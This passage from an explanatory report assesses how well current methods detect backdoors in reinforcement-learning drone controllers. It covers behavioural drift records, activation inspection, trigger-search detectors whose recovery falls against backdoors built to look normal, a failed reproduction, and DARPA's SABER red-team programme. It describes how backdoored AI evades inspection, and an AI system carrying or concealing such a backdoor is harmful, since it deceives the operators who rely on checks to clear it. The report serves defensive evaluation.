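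Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the program needs a reliable record of clean behaviour, and that a new opponent or an updated controller may make that record out of date. A navy that had received only the backdoored version would have no clean controller to compare it with, but it could still record normal patrols on which the trigger did not appear. The researchers have not tested the program against an adversary who trains the backdoor to keep the drift low.

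### Looking inside the network

An inspector with access to the controller can also record its activations, the values that its artificial neurons produce as it works. Some methods sort these values into groups, in the hope that a backdoor will form its own group. This can work only if the backdoor affects the activations while it is inactive. *UNIDOOR* (2025) found that the activations of clean controllers were indistinguishable from those of controllers with an inactive backdoor.

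That finding seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' claim that a backdoor shifts a controller's choices even when no trigger is present. Both may be right, since the two studies involved different backdoors, and the comparison of activations used a simplified picture that might not show a small statistical difference. An inspector therefore should not treat normal-looking activations as proof that a controller has no backdoor.

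Other detectors present possible triggers and look for an abnormal drop in the controller's score. *BLAST* (2025) reports that one of them, BIRD, identified only two of nine backdoored teams of cooperating controllers. Both of these papers came from researchers who were designing backdoors and so had an interest in showing that existing checks fail. But a detector that misses seven of nine cases is a poor basis for clearing a drone, even if those cases were unusually hard.

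Results also depend heavily on the kind of backdoor. In tests by Yu and colleagues, BIRD restored 88 per cent of the lost performance against ordinary backdoors, but 64 per cent against one designed to keep the controller's score looking normal during training. With another defence, SHINE, recovery fell from 100 to 72 per cent.

Few independent checks of these figures exist, and one failed. Chen and colleagues ran SHINE's official code and exchanged several emails with its first author, but could not match its published performance. The failure may come from a difference in set-up rather than a flaw in SHINE. It still matters to a navy, which would have to make such a method work on its own controller without the inventor's help.

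### DARPA's plan for tests in the field

All these controllers played games or ran simulated machines. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) similarly notes that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratories, with full control of the data and access to the AI's inner workings. An attack that succeeds there may fail in dust, rain or poor light, but the risk could also be greater in the field, where an adversary can combine several methods.

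In March 2025, DARPA announced a programme to study the operational security risks of autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that the armed forces could field within one to three years. DARPA's *SABER* states that these risks "remain largely unknown". The programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is to build a red team, a group that plays the adversary, and have it attack such systems.

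The programme is to last 24 months. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes four months of planning, nine months of exercises with ground vehicles, a repeat with drones, and a final stage to write up the methods. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, argues that earlier work focused too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings that an adversary could also use to reach it.

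DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) confirms that tampering with the computer running a model is a valid attack. It excludes language models and limits the programme to discriminative AI, which is software that sorts its inputs into categories, such as a program that recognises boats. The programme clearly covers drone 3's camera software. It is less clear whether it covers a controller that learned to fly by reinforcement learning, although a bidder's question mentioned such controllers.

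Proposals were due on 6 May 2025, but DARPA's pages list no start date or results. If work began in the second half of 2025 and kept to the plan, the drone exercises would start between August 2026 and January 2027.
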